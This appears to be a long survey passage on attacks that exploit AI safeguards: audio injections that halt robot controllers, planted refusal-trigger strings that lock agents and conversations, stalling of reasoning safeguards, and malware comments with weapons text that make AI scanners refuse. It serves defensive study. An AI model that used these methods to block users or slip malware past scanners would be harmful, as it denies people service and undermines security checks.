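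Direct orders to stop worked better than descriptions of a hazard. The most effective description was of an overheating motor, which couldn't be seen on the robot's camera. A claim about liquid on the floor did much worse, probably because the camera image showed a dry floor.

Two different warnings were more effective than the same one twice. On Qwen3-VL, one of the strongest phrases stopped the robot 70% of the time. Repeating it lowered the rate to 46%, while adding a different phrase instead raised it to 90%. With three different phrases, Gemini stopped the robot 98% of the time. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That would be sensible if the warnings came from separate people or sensors, but here they all came from one attacker.

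They then tried seven system prompts. They call all seven defences, although one is a baseline that tells the model to trust what it hears. The table shows averages across the four models for the five most effective phrases. "Any disruption" includes stopping, calling a person unnecessarily, and spending a turn acknowledging the warning instead of doing the task.

| What the prompt tells the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
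|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (baseline) | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Look for confirmation in the picture | 31% | 50% |
| Be cautious but don't stop completely | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| Act only on three or more signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

The paper concludes that defences change the form of the disruption but don't end it. Its main example is Qwen3-VL with the prompt to distrust all audio. The model stopped the robot in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it replied that it had heard the warning and would carry on. Each such reply takes the place of a step in the task, so an attacker who keeps playing warnings can keep the robot replying instead of working.

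Qwen3-VL often behaved this way without an attack, and that weakens this example. The paper reports that the attack increased disruption by 31.5 percentage points, which means that about two-thirds of the trials without injected audio were already disrupted. On Gemini, the same prompt cut disruption of any kind from 77% to 5%, so it mostly stopped the attack in that test.

Longer conversations support the conclusion better. When the attacker could inject phrases over four turns, the distrustful prompt limited InternVL's stop rate to 16.5%, but 79% of the attacked turns were still disrupted to some degree. In the single-decision tests, InternVL showed less than 4% disruption without an attack, so its ordinary behaviour probably explains little of the 79%. Gemini's disruption rate in the longer conversations was 31%.

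The distrustful prompt also left all four models responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A real warning and a fake one can use the same words, and a transcript doesn't show who spoke them, so the instruction to obey only registered voices had little effect.

Steinberg and Gal also attacked a version of Qwen3-VL from which someone had removed the safety training by editing its parameters, a kind of test that is missing for TabooRAG. The attack stopped the robot 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the original model. In this model, at least, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to act on instructions and warnings, not from safety training. The result may not carry over to RAG, where the model has to refuse a question instead of obeying an order to stop, but it is a reason not to assume that shared safety rules explain every attack that transfers.

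The researchers recommend verifying the speaker's voice before the text reaches the model, or giving safety decisions to a separate system. They didn't test either approach, and they ran all their experiments in simulation. Sending the operator's commands through a separate text channel helped somewhat. Across all phrases and prompts, injected audio stopped the robot 2% to 4% of the time when the commands arrived as text, compared with 5% to 14% when they also arrived as audio.

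## When does one false positive lock a user out?

A refusal usually denies the user one answer. It becomes a lockout if the block continues after the exchange that triggered it, whether for the rest of the conversation or across the whole account. Login systems had this problem long before AI safeguards did, because locking an account to stop password guessing also lets a stranger lock out its owner.

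### Freezing an account with wrong passwords

Many login systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so that nobody can try thousands of them. Failures count against the account no matter who enters them, so anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, identifies the security feature itself as the weakness.

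A companion entry, MITRE's *CWE-645*, covers lockouts that are too strict and too easy to trigger. Its example is an eBay auction. The site showed the highest bidder's username, so a rival could enter three wrong passwords for the bidder's account in the last few minutes and win while the bidder was locked out. eBay may be the wrong company, since Pinkas and Sander (2002), in *Securing Passwords Against Dictionary Attacks*, attribute the trick to bidders on Yahoo's auctions. They cite a news report that eBay didn't lock accounts, because of risks like this one and the cost of support calls, which they put at more than $25 each.

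Strict rules are the cheapest to abuse. If a system locks an account for T minutes after n failures, an attacker can keep it locked with about 60n / T wrong guesses an hour. Liu, Squires and colleagues, in *Account Lockouts*, list several recommended limits, which give these rates:

| Source of the limit | Failures allowed | Length of lock | Wrong guesses per hour to keep the account locked |
|---|---|---|---|
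| SANS Institute | 5 | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Card-payment rules (PCI) | 6 | 30 minutes | 12 |
| Microsoft, for Windows Server | 10 | 15 minutes | 40 |
| Microsoft, for its Azure cloud | 10 | 1 minute | 600 |
| Older US government guidance, at its most lenient | 100 | 30 seconds | 12,000 |

An attacker can easily reach even the last rate. Liu and colleagues sent about 200 guesses a minute to a test account at a multinational organisation that had agreed to the experiment. This took only 13 kilobytes per second and kept the account locked until they stopped. Among the 2,066 organisations they examined, about 58% of the universities and 77% of the companies had a login page open to the same attack. Employees often use one login for many services, so a single lock can cut them off from all of those services.

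Public websites were less exposed, partly because many had weak limits or none. *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested 182 popular sites. On 28 of them, an attacker who triggered the lock also shut out the real user. On 131, an attacker could keep guessing, though some of these sites required them to slow down or change address.

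### Why delays replaced hard locks

CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a US government security requirement, explains that automatic lockouts are mostly temporary because they could cause denial of service. A delay that grows with each failure reduces that risk further, because the owner needs only a few attempts and a guesser needs many. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, describes a delay that starts at one second and doubles each time. Three typing mistakes then make the owner wait 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 seconds, while 20 wrong guesses make an attacker wait 2²⁰ − 1 seconds, or about 12 days.

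But a long enough delay also locks the user out. After 12 failures the next wait is 34 minutes, and an attacker who enters another wrong password as each wait ends can still keep the owner out. Delays therefore work best when the system can tell the attacker from the owner, for example by network address, location or a test that a bot would fail. OWASP also suggests letting owners back in through the "forgotten password" page while the account is locked.

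NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US government standard, combine the two approaches. After at most 100 consecutive failures, the system must disable the password until the owner completes a process to restore it. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have a 0.01% chance of success. Before that point, the system may impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, so an attacker would need between 50 minutes and four days to use all 100 attempts. If the owner logs in during that time, the count should reset to zero.

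### A conversation that keeps failing

Chat software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, because the model doesn't store earlier turns. A safeguard that checks the model's entire input therefore rechecks those turns each time. Anthropic warns developers that a refused conversation will keep producing refusals until they remove or rephrase the turn that caused them, or clear the history.

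Suppose the assistant opens a web page at turn 3 of a 40-turn conversation, and the page contains text that always triggers the safeguard. The safeguard then blocks 38 of the 40 turns. In general, such text arriving at turn k of an n-turn conversation blocks n − k + 1 turns. A person would give up long before turn 40, but a program working through a list of tasks might not, especially since Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses.

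The damage also depends on what the software removes. If it goes back to the end of turn 2, the user keeps both good turns. If it deletes only the latest message, the flagged text is still there at turn 3 and the block continues. The sample code in Anthropic's guide clears the entire history, which ends the block but also deletes the good turns before it. If the text arrives at turn 38, it blocks only three turns, but clearing the history loses 37 good ones. Even a new conversation will fail if the text is in a saved memory or a template that the software adds every time.

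Unlike a password lock, this block has no timer. Waiting doesn't help unless the conversation becomes so long that the software drops its early turns. (Retrying on a fallback model sometimes does.)

Some triggers should stay effective longer than others. The optimised texts that Zhang and colleagues tested worked best on short requests, so one planted at turn 3 might lose its effect as harmless conversation builds up.

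Text can set off a filter even when no attacker planted it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* warned that the filters on that older model could react to encoded data and to git commit hashes, the codes that identify changes to a software project. Coding assistants routinely read these, and a hash that set off the filter would stay in the history just as planted text does.

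### Anthropic's refusal test string

Anthropic itself published the best-known trigger, a string of characters that made Claude refuse when used as the prompt. Its documentation offered the string in 2025 so that developers could test whether their software copes with a refusal, including one that cuts off an answer partway, without writing a harmful request for each test.

The refusal string resembles the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test their scanners. TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude, drew this comparison in *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) after someone used the string against it. It also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because people run EICAR on their own scanners, while a stranger can leave the refusal string where someone else's AI will read it.

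Planted copies of the string had an effect because Claude reacted to it even in the middle of other text. If Claude had reacted only when the string was the entire prompt, developers could still have tested their software, and planted copies would have done nothing.

Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* credits the original research to Austin Parker. In January 2026, morattisec posted on a social network that Claude seemed to stop when given a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asked what it was, because the page contained the string.

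Some website owners then used the string to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of LLM-written spam, added it to every page of the blog. When someone asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The method was unreliable at first because, in Aphyr's tests, the string worked only where the page marked it as computer code, and Claude often read an older stored copy. In February, cerement posted the string on another site, in *of agents and refusals* (2026).

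Site owners can reasonably want to turn AI systems away, but the string could also end a conversation that was mostly about something else. The person using Claude might not have known that the page was off limits.

### The string on Wikipedia

In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor posted the string on the talk page, where people leave messages for an account, of TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been writing articles without the approval that bots need. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent fell silent. An editor tried again several days later with no effect, then found evidence that the agent's operator had changed its code in between.

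Other accounts seem to contradict this. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reported that the string didn't work. TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, also said it had no effect on the agent's responses, though the agent's post three days earlier had described its sessions failing. The accounts are consistent if the later ones describe only the second attempt. An AI agent's blog isn't strong evidence of how the agent works, but the code change supports the earlier post.

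That post also shows that a block can continue after the agent stops reading the page that triggered it. The agent ran on a schedule, and its session ended every time it read the talk page. Finding out why took twelve hours. The logs showed usage policy violations and no errors, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, so the operator first removed its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, presumably because the string was already in the context saved from earlier runs. The operator had to clear that context and filter the string out of new material.

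Other developers added similar protection. A transcript on Traces, a site for sharing coding sessions, describes a filter in the assistant program Clawdbot that kept the string out of saved conversations. Sublime Security's *Anthropic Magic String in HTML* (2026) is an email rule that looks for the string in messages and their attachments, including text in images. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* also recommends keeping jobs separate so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch. Filtering was easy because the string never varied, unlike optimised trigger text or a fake court order.

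Frichette considered the string a risk for developers who pass untrusted text to Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. That seems too generous to Anthropic, because although developers could filter the string, only Anthropic could decide whether it worked in the middle of a web page.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, and the string no longer stopped Claude. In its current guide to refusals, Anthropic omits the string but still tells developers to reset the conversation, because any other text that triggers the classifier can persist in the same way.

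### Can flags cost someone their account?

Refusals can have a small effect on an account because Anthropic counts refused requests towards the account's rate limit, the cap on how much it can send in a given period. A program that keeps retrying a poisoned conversation could therefore use up the allowance the account needs for other work, although the effect should end soon after the retries do.

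Losing the account is much more serious, and it can happen to someone whose intentions are unclear. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one scientist who reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers it investigated meant harm, but it closed their accounts because they had tried to conceal sensitive work. An attacker could use a planted document to introduce a sensitive subject but would find it harder to fake a pattern of concealment, so this case is weak evidence that planted text alone could get an account closed.

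It is unclear whether a flag counts against the user when someone else wrote the text that caused it. TomWikiAssist's logs recorded a stranger's text as usage policy violations, but neither the agent's posts nor The Wikipedian mentions any penalty from Anthropic. The known incidents with the test string stopped sessions and conversations, but none is a documented case of someone deliberately getting another person's account suspended.

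Whether that would work depends largely on how a provider counts flags. If a provider automatically suspended accounts after ten flagged requests, a program that kept sending requests in the 40-turn conversation would reach the limit at turn 12, all because of one web page. The provider could avoid this by counting each flagged text once. It couldn't safely ignore every flag on outside text, though, because a user could then put a harmful request in a document and ask the model to follow it.

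Counting flags would also penalise some people for permitted work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* says that security professionals the company has approved may still be blocked on allowed tasks. The type of flag could also matter, and an attacker can sometimes choose which type to trigger, as Shi and colleagues did with their altered pictures.

Appealing such a penalty is harder than recovering an account locked after wrong password guesses, which only requires proof of identity. A user whose request was flagged has to show instead that the text was harmless or that someone else put it there. Anthropic's refusal message doesn't identify the passage responsible, so the user would need a record of everything the model had read.

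For one policy category, Anthropic tells developers who want to question a refusal to reword the request and, if Claude still declines, to contact support with the request's ID. This could correct a mistaken block, but the user would also need the provider to remove the flag from any count kept against the account. NIST's remedy of resetting the count after a successful login wouldn't work here, because a later harmless request doesn't show that the flagged one was harmless.

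## What can an attacker amplify?

An amplification factor is hard to interpret without units for both the harm and the resources the attacker uses. Classical network attacks multiply either traffic or computation. An attack on a safeguard can similarly multiply computation, but it can also multiply refusals, in which case the factor depends on how many people's requests include the attacker's text.

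### Small requests, large replies

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests to public servers and gives the victim's address as the return address. The servers send their replies to the victim, who asked for nothing. This hides the attacker, and it also multiplies the traffic if the replies are larger than the requests. Rossow (2014), in *Amplification Hell*, measured the increase with the bandwidth amplification factor, which ignores packet headers:

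factor = bytes the server sends to the victim / bytes the attacker sends to the server.

Rossow found 14 protocols that attackers could use this way, with average amplification factors from 3.8 to 556.9. The highest was for NTP, which computers use to set their clocks. An attacker could send an NTP server an 8-byte request for a list of its recent clients, and the server could reply with up to 100 packets of 440 bytes each, or 5,500 times as much data. The worst tenth of the servers had an average factor of 4,670. An attacker using those servers had to send only about 21 kilobits per second to direct 100 megabits per second at a victim.

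Security features can make amplification worse. DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, has an extension called DNSSEC that adds digital signatures to the answers. The signatures make the answers longer, and servers that used DNSSEC multiplied an attacker's traffic by 54.6 on average.

Safeguards offer little of this kind of amplification, because a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces and goes to the person who asked.

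### Small inputs, long computation

An algorithmic-complexity attack sends input that makes a program work far harder than usual. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, demonstrated it on hash tables, which programs use to find stored items quickly. A hash table sorts items into many small groups, so the program has to search only one group. If an attacker chooses items that all land in the same group, the program compares each new item with every earlier one. Storing n items then takes up to

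n(n − 1) / 2

comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 items. When Crosby and Wallach gave the programming language Perl about 90,000 such strings, it took almost two hours to store them instead of less than two seconds. Twice as many strings would take four times as long.

They also attacked Bro, a system that watches a network for intrusions. Sending it 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, made it miss as much as 71% of the traffic. Bro only monitored traffic, so the packets it missed still reached their destinations and could have included a real intrusion.

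In *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, Smith, Estan and Jha (2006) slowed another intrusion detector, Snort, by up to 1.5 million times. A Snort rule lists conditions that a packet must meet in order. When a later condition failed, Snort went back and tried every other way of meeting the earlier ones. A packet that meets each of three conditions in 100 places can make Snort try 100³, or a million, combinations. One attack packet every three seconds kept Snort disabled. The researchers fixed this by having Snort record which checks had already failed. Attack packets then took at most about ten times as long as ordinary ones, and Snort again detected every intrusion in their test.

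DNSSEC had a similar weakness. Its rules required software to try every matching key on every signature until one worked, so that a lookup would succeed even if some keys were wrong. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a response with 582 matching keys and 340 invalid signatures, which led to 582 × 340 = 197,880 checks. A single response took about 2 million times as many processor instructions as a normal one and stalled DNS servers for between about a minute and 16 hours, depending on the software.

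In all these cases, the program does what its designers intended, but on input they didn't expect. Safeguards that reason at length before giving a verdict have the same problem.

### Blocked requests per planted document

For a blocking document, the simplest measure of amplification is the number of requests it blocks. If a system receives N questions a day, retrieves the document for a share r of them and refuses a share s of those, the document blocks

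N × r × s

requests a day. Suppose that N is 50,000, r is 2% and s is 60%. The system retrieves the document 1,000 times a day and refuses 600 of those requests. If nobody removes the document for a month, it blocks about 18,000.

The number of blocked requests depends on readership, not on the attacker's bandwidth. In a system that receives 500 questions a day, the same document would block six of them. The attacker uploads the document once, and making it longer blocks more people only if the system then retrieves it more often or refuses more readily. An attacker can measure a reflection factor in advance, because it depends mainly on the protocol and the server, but may only be able to guess the readership.

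The 2% is the most optimistic number in the example, because documents work best on the questions they were written for, and one document usually affects few different questions. Suo and colleagues' tests with grouped questions provide some evidence on this. On HotpotQA, they planted 785 texts and GPT-4 refused about 79% of 4,232 questions, or 4.3 refused questions per text. The same calculation gives about 0.6 on Natural Questions and 0.5 on MS-MARCO, so grouping the questions produced real amplification on only one of the three datasets.

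Each question appears only once in a dataset, however, while users of a real service may ask the same one hundreds of times a day. At 4.3 questions per text, a document would block 600 requests a day if the system refused each question about 140 times. That is plausible for a company's returns policy or a story in the news, but not for an obscure subject. An attacker who wants to block many requests therefore gains more by targeting a popular question than by writing a cleverer document.

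Trigger text in one user's template can affect only that user's requests. An attacker who poisons a classifier's updates can affect every matching request the classifier checks, without needing the system to retrieve anything.

### Stalling a safeguard that reasons

*From Shield to Target*, published in June 2026, is about safeguards that write out an analysis before each action an agent takes. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so text on a web page or in a file can delay the agent by making the analysis longer, even when the verdict is correct.

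Such a safeguard normally follows a template in which it lists types of risk, assesses each, weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. The planted text looks like more of this template, with extra risks to consider, more questions about each and instructions not to cut the analysis short. The safeguard processes these additions as part of the template. In one example, about 800 characters of planted text led to more than 50,000 characters of analysis.

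The researchers searched for effective texts much as they had for trigger text. The program kept the five best versions, showed a language model the safeguard's full reasoning, and had it write five variations on each. It then kept the versions that produced the longest analysis. The search ran on TS-Guard-8B, which anyone can download, so the attacker didn't need access to the eventual target.

The researchers tested the results on eight models, including TS-Guard-8B itself. The analysis became 13 to 63 times as long. They describe this as an increase in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, but they counted characters. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six earlier methods of making models write at length made the analysis at most 1.2 times as long, while the new attack made it 27.7 times as long. The comparison covers only that model, and the researchers had to rebuild two of the earlier methods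 partly from scratch because nobody had released the code.

One of those two methods is very effective against main models. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 5 to 10 requests a minute could cut a simulated LLM service to about 1% of its normal output. Finding a suitable prompt cost less than a dollar. Against the safeguard, a partly rebuilt version of this method increased the analysis by only 11%. *From Shield to Target* offers a reasonable explanation: a safeguard treats an unrelated puzzle or a strange string as something to assess, not as a task to carry out. The new attack works because it resembles the safeguard's own task.

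A higher ratio doesn't always mean a longer analysis. In one test, an attack lengthened Qwen3.5-9B's analysis about 23 times, from about 21,000 characters to more than 480,000. This was the longest analysis, although the ratio was well below the maximum of 63.

The researchers also ran the attack on complete agents. The table shows the results for the text placement that caused the largest increase.

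| Agent | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent doing online shopping | Time | 27.6 times | 131 times |
| Several agents passing messages | Time | 8.0 times | 148 times |
| Coding agent reading a project's README file | Tokens | 25.9 times | 36.3 times |

The 148-fold increase comes from a single safeguard call that took 730.8 seconds, or just over 12 minutes. The average increase was much lower and varied by subject. Token use rose by a factor of 12.3 on healthcare tasks but only 1.3 on legal ones.

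A fourth test used an agent that controls a desktop computer. Its safeguard, ShieldAgent, normally stops after about 170 tokens per check. The researchers got 18.4 times as many tokens by forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point. That requires control of the software running the safeguard, which they say the attacker doesn't have, so this result needs more caution. I read it as evidence that safeguards trained to answer briefly are hard to stall with text alone.

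Other safeguards produce even less text. According to *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 gives its verdict in about three tokens and 29 milliseconds, which leaves almost nothing for an attacker to lengthen. RealGuard itself reasons through the model's internal numbers instead of in writing, and takes 27 to 57 milliseconds depending on its size. Safeguards with short verdicts can still produce false positives, as the trigger texts for Llama Guard 3 showed.

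It is unclear how far the results apply to the safeguards in commercial coding agents. The researchers couldn't see those safeguards' reasoning, so they tested OpenHands, an open-source agent. Some models in the study, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are also several generations old.

### One safeguard, several agents

Stalling does more damage when agents share a safeguard. In one test, a supervising agent gave tasks to four workers, and a single safeguard checked their messages one at a time. One worker read a poisoned document and occupied the safeguard for more than 12 minutes. The other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the group completed 23.3% less work in the same time.

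This is close to what happened to the DNS servers. When Heftrig and colleagues gave a server two threads, so it could run two tasks at once, a single attack request blocked about half the traffic. With four threads they needed more requests, but 13 every 90 seconds still kept the server down for the full two hours of the test. Running more copies of a safeguard should likewise raise the number of stalls an attacker needs.

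A planted document can cause those stalls without further effort from the attacker, because each agent that reads it starts another long analysis. In the shopping test, the safeguard's token use rose from 793 to 31,203 per task. If the 1,000 daily retrievals in the earlier example were all by agents doing similar tasks, one document would add about 30 million tokens a day. Nobody measured an attack on that scale, and the real total would depend on the safeguard, but computation, like refusals, would increase with the number of agents that read the document.

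### Why a limit on reasoning doesn't settle it

The obvious remedy is to stop the safeguard after a fixed number of tokens or seconds, but the system must then fail open or fail closed if the safeguard hasn't reached a verdict. *From Shield to Target* compared both options on the same ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Safeguard tokens per task | Checks that timed out |
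|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, fail open | 6 of 10 | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, fail closed | 3 of 10 | 5,644 | 34 |

When the system failed open, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps. The safeguard never finished checking 10 of them, including the ones that filled in the payment details and submitted the order. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completed tasks could easily be chance, so the counts of blocked and unchecked actions are stronger evidence than the completion rates.

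The researchers conclude that the attacker wins either way, which is true for the agent that read the planted text. But a limit is still worth having, because it cut token use by more than 80% and other agents sharing the safeguard would wait less.

Limits worked better for DNSSEC, after several failed attempts. One early patch stopped after 32 failed checks, and Heftrig and colleagues got around it by spreading the work over more requests. Another stopped after a single failure, so they switched to an attack that used a different calculation. The first patch that blocked every version of the attack limited the total number of checks as well as the failures. The limits could be strict because ordinary websites almost never need many keys with the same label. Among a million popular domains, only two had keys that shared a label, and neither had more than two such keys.

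Failing closed also does little harm in DNS, because a server that reaches its limit returns an error for the attacker's own domain, which few other people want to visit. It does more harm in a safeguard, where the attacker's text is part of a legitimate user's task, so the system blocks an action that the user asked for.

*From Shield to Target* considers two other defences. One is to filter the text before it reaches the safeguard. A common prompt-injection detector gave the planted texts a probability below 0.1% of being injections, compared with 100% for classic injections. Gibberish filters also miss the planted texts, because they are fluent and look like safety documentation.

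The researchers expect a more capable safeguard to make the problem worse, because better models follow the planted template more faithfully. Their results don't clearly support this. In the shopping test, token use rose 39.3-fold on GPT-4o mini but only 4.5-fold on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The difference may be partly because DeepSeek-R1 writes more to begin with. The researchers also suggest training safeguards to resist such templates, but they didn't test this.

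Snort could skip a repeated check because its result would always be the same. That fix has no obvious counterpart in a safeguard that writes out its analysis, because the safeguard can't determine in advance that a twentieth paragraph won't change its verdict.

### Retries, charges and human review

Refusals and delays can lead to further costs for users and providers. Some of these have direct evidence, but others are only reasonable guesses.

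| Cost | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | 793 to 31,203 per shopping task | Measured |
| New false positives | Planted text led a coding agent to rate harmless actions as high risk | Measured, but without a clear rate |
| Longer coding tasks | Safeguard time rises from 138 seconds to 59 minutes | Calculated from shorter measurements |
| Automatic retries | A DNS server stalled about six times as long | Measured for DNS, inferred for safeguards |
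| Charges and quota | Anthropic bills for some refusals and counts them towards rate limits | Documented, but the cost in an attack is inferred |
| Human review | Users appeal and staff investigate | Inferred |

OpenHands rated no action as high risk without the planted text, but with it, some legitimate development work received ratings that could get it blocked. Text that an attacker wrote to waste time can therefore also deny service by causing false positives.

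The 59 minutes for a coding task seems to be an estimate rather than a measurement. The safeguard normally took about 9.2 seconds per action, or 138 seconds for 15 actions. Multiplying that by 25.9, the average factor by which token use increased, gives just under an hour. This assumes that time grows in proportion to tokens and that the planted text affects every action equally.

Automatic retries can multiply either kind of attack. Unbound, one of the DNS servers that Heftrig and colleagues tested, requested the data again up to five times after a failed check. A single attack request stalled it for 1,014 seconds, compared with 176 seconds with retries turned off. If an AI application also retried five times and every attempt included the same planted document, the 600 blocked requests in the earlier example would become 3,600.

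How often this would happen depends on the software. A program that retries only after errors would treat one of Anthropic's refusals as a success and move on. An agent might still try another route to the same goal. In the shopping test, twice as many checks timed out when the system failed closed as when it failed open, perhaps because the agent kept proposing new actions after each block.

Charges are easier to estimate. Suppose each of the 600 refused requests contains 20,000 tokens and falls into a category the provider charges for, at a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens. The refusals would cost users $60 a day.

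Human review could cost more than the computation. If 5% of the 600 users appealed and each appeal took ten minutes to review, one document would create 30 appeals and five hours of work a day. A provider can add servers quickly, but hiring and training reviewers takes longer. Until the new reviewers are ready, people with unrelated appeals would wait behind those 30.

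## What happens when malware provokes a refusal from the AI that inspects it?

Many software teams now have a language model inspect unfamiliar code before they install it. In 2026 some malware authors began adding text about weapons to their files, apparently so that the model's safeguards would stop the inspection. This is the clearest malicious use of induced refusals outside the laboratory, although nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell security products. The attackers don't need access to anyone's prompt template, because the scanner passes their file to the model.

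### Weapons text in software packages

Programmers download much of their code as packages from public collections such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A worm called Shai-Hulud spreads through these collections by stealing passwords and access keys from a developer's computer and using them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages.

On 8 June 2026, attackers published infected versions of six Python packages used in genomics and machine learning. Raj (2026) analysed them for the security company Endor Labs in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*. Each package included a JavaScript file. In the file Raj describes in detail, the first 99 lines were a comment, text that a computer skips when it runs a program. The comment contained requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons, and the malware began on line 101.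 Another security company, Socket, had already found 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the wider campaign, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*.

Researchers had to infer the comment's purpose from its content and position. Raj thought it was padding meant to pollute the part of the file that AI tools see first. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Socket's report, which listed a refusal as one of several possible effects, along with confusing the model or making it classify the file too early. The headline of *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) made the stronger claim that scanners skip the malicious code. Neither Raj nor the passage from Socket shows a scanner in use skipping the code.

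Ordinary detection still worked. PyPI quarantined all six packages within 30 minutes, after Endor Labs reported them. Someone had uploaded these Python packages with a JavaScript tool, and the new versions matched nothing in the projects' public source code. A scanner can detect both signs without reading the comment. Socket called the comment "not a magical bypass", because conventional rules and behavioural checks still catch the malware. But the attackers' account began receiving stolen data within about 20 minutes of publication, so the quarantine probably came too late for some victims.

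### GuardBreaker

In August 2026 the security company ESET described the same idea in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that brings in further malware, and a comment in the script contained a decoy request about a nuclear weapon. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group usually targets transport and energy and has handed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

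ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That is plausible, since the group's recent attacks also checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. However, a comment takes almost no effort to add, so its presence doesn't show that the attackers knew of a particular scanner. ESET doesn't report that the comment stopped any inspection.

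### From a refusal to a missed infection

A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanning software handles it badly:

1. The scanner puts the file into a prompt that asks a model whether the file is dangerous.
2. The safeguard judges the prompt, including the file, and reacts to the weapons text.
3. The safeguard blocks the analysis, so the scanner receives a refusal.
4. The scanner's software decides what to do with the file.

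The block is a false positive, because the user wanted an inspection, not advice on weapons. It becomes the scanner's false negative only if the software treats a missing answer as a clean result, and so fails open. This mistake is easy to make because a program that searches the reply for the word "malicious" won't find it in a reply that only apologizes. Anthropic's refusals also arrive as successful responses, so the program may not register an error.

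In Barreno and colleagues' terms, this is an availability attack on the safeguard that produces an integrity attack on the scanner. In the closest older case, an attack disabled the Snort intrusion detector, which let other hostile traffic pass unexamined. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who disguised their text, the malware author doesn't need to disguise the weapons text, because it only has to get past automated software.

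How much malware gets through depends on the other checks. Suppose that the safeguard refuses a share s of the files that contain the text, and that the other checks independently catch a share c of them. If the software treats refusals as clean, the share of these files that gets through because of refusals is

s × (1 − c).

If s is 90% and c is 80%, malware gets through 18% of the time. If the AI is the only check, that rises to 90%. If the software holds every refused file until something else has cleared it, no malware gets through because of the refusal alone.

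*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), an article from the security company JFrog, recommends treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to conventional analysis, a person, or a sandbox (an isolated environment where a program can run without doing damage). ESET also advises further checks when output is missing.

If scanners treated every refusal as proof of malware, someone could add weapons text to a harmless project, perhaps in a contributed test file, and get it blocked for everyone who wanted to use it. Some legitimate packages also contain such text, including collections of prompts for testing safeguards. Scanners therefore need a third outcome besides "clean" and "malicious".

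### One file in several products

Cohen gave several AI products the same file from the npm part of the Shai-Hulud campaign. The file began with text made to look like classified material about weapons.

| Product | How the researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode they tried, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Blocked |
| Gemini | Programming interface (API) | Blocked |
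| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Not broken down by mode | Found the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen | On the researchers' own computer | Found the malware and the planted text |

The two Gemini results are the most informative because Cohen attributes them to the same model with different safeguards. A scanner could therefore fail on a file that its developer had seen the chatbot analyse correctly.

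In the blocked cases, Cohen could sometimes see part of the model's answer before it disappeared. The model had begun to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when the safeguard replaced its analysis with a refusal. This fits poorly with the article's own description of a scanner that never reads the malware, since the model had read at least some of it in those cases.

Cohen argues that the text would work anywhere in the file when a safeguard judges the whole file at once. Putting it first also works on tools that read a file in order or read only the beginning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, trigger texts worked less well on Llama Guard at random positions and in long requests. This gives some reason to doubt Cohen's claim, but those texts were much shorter and less explicit.

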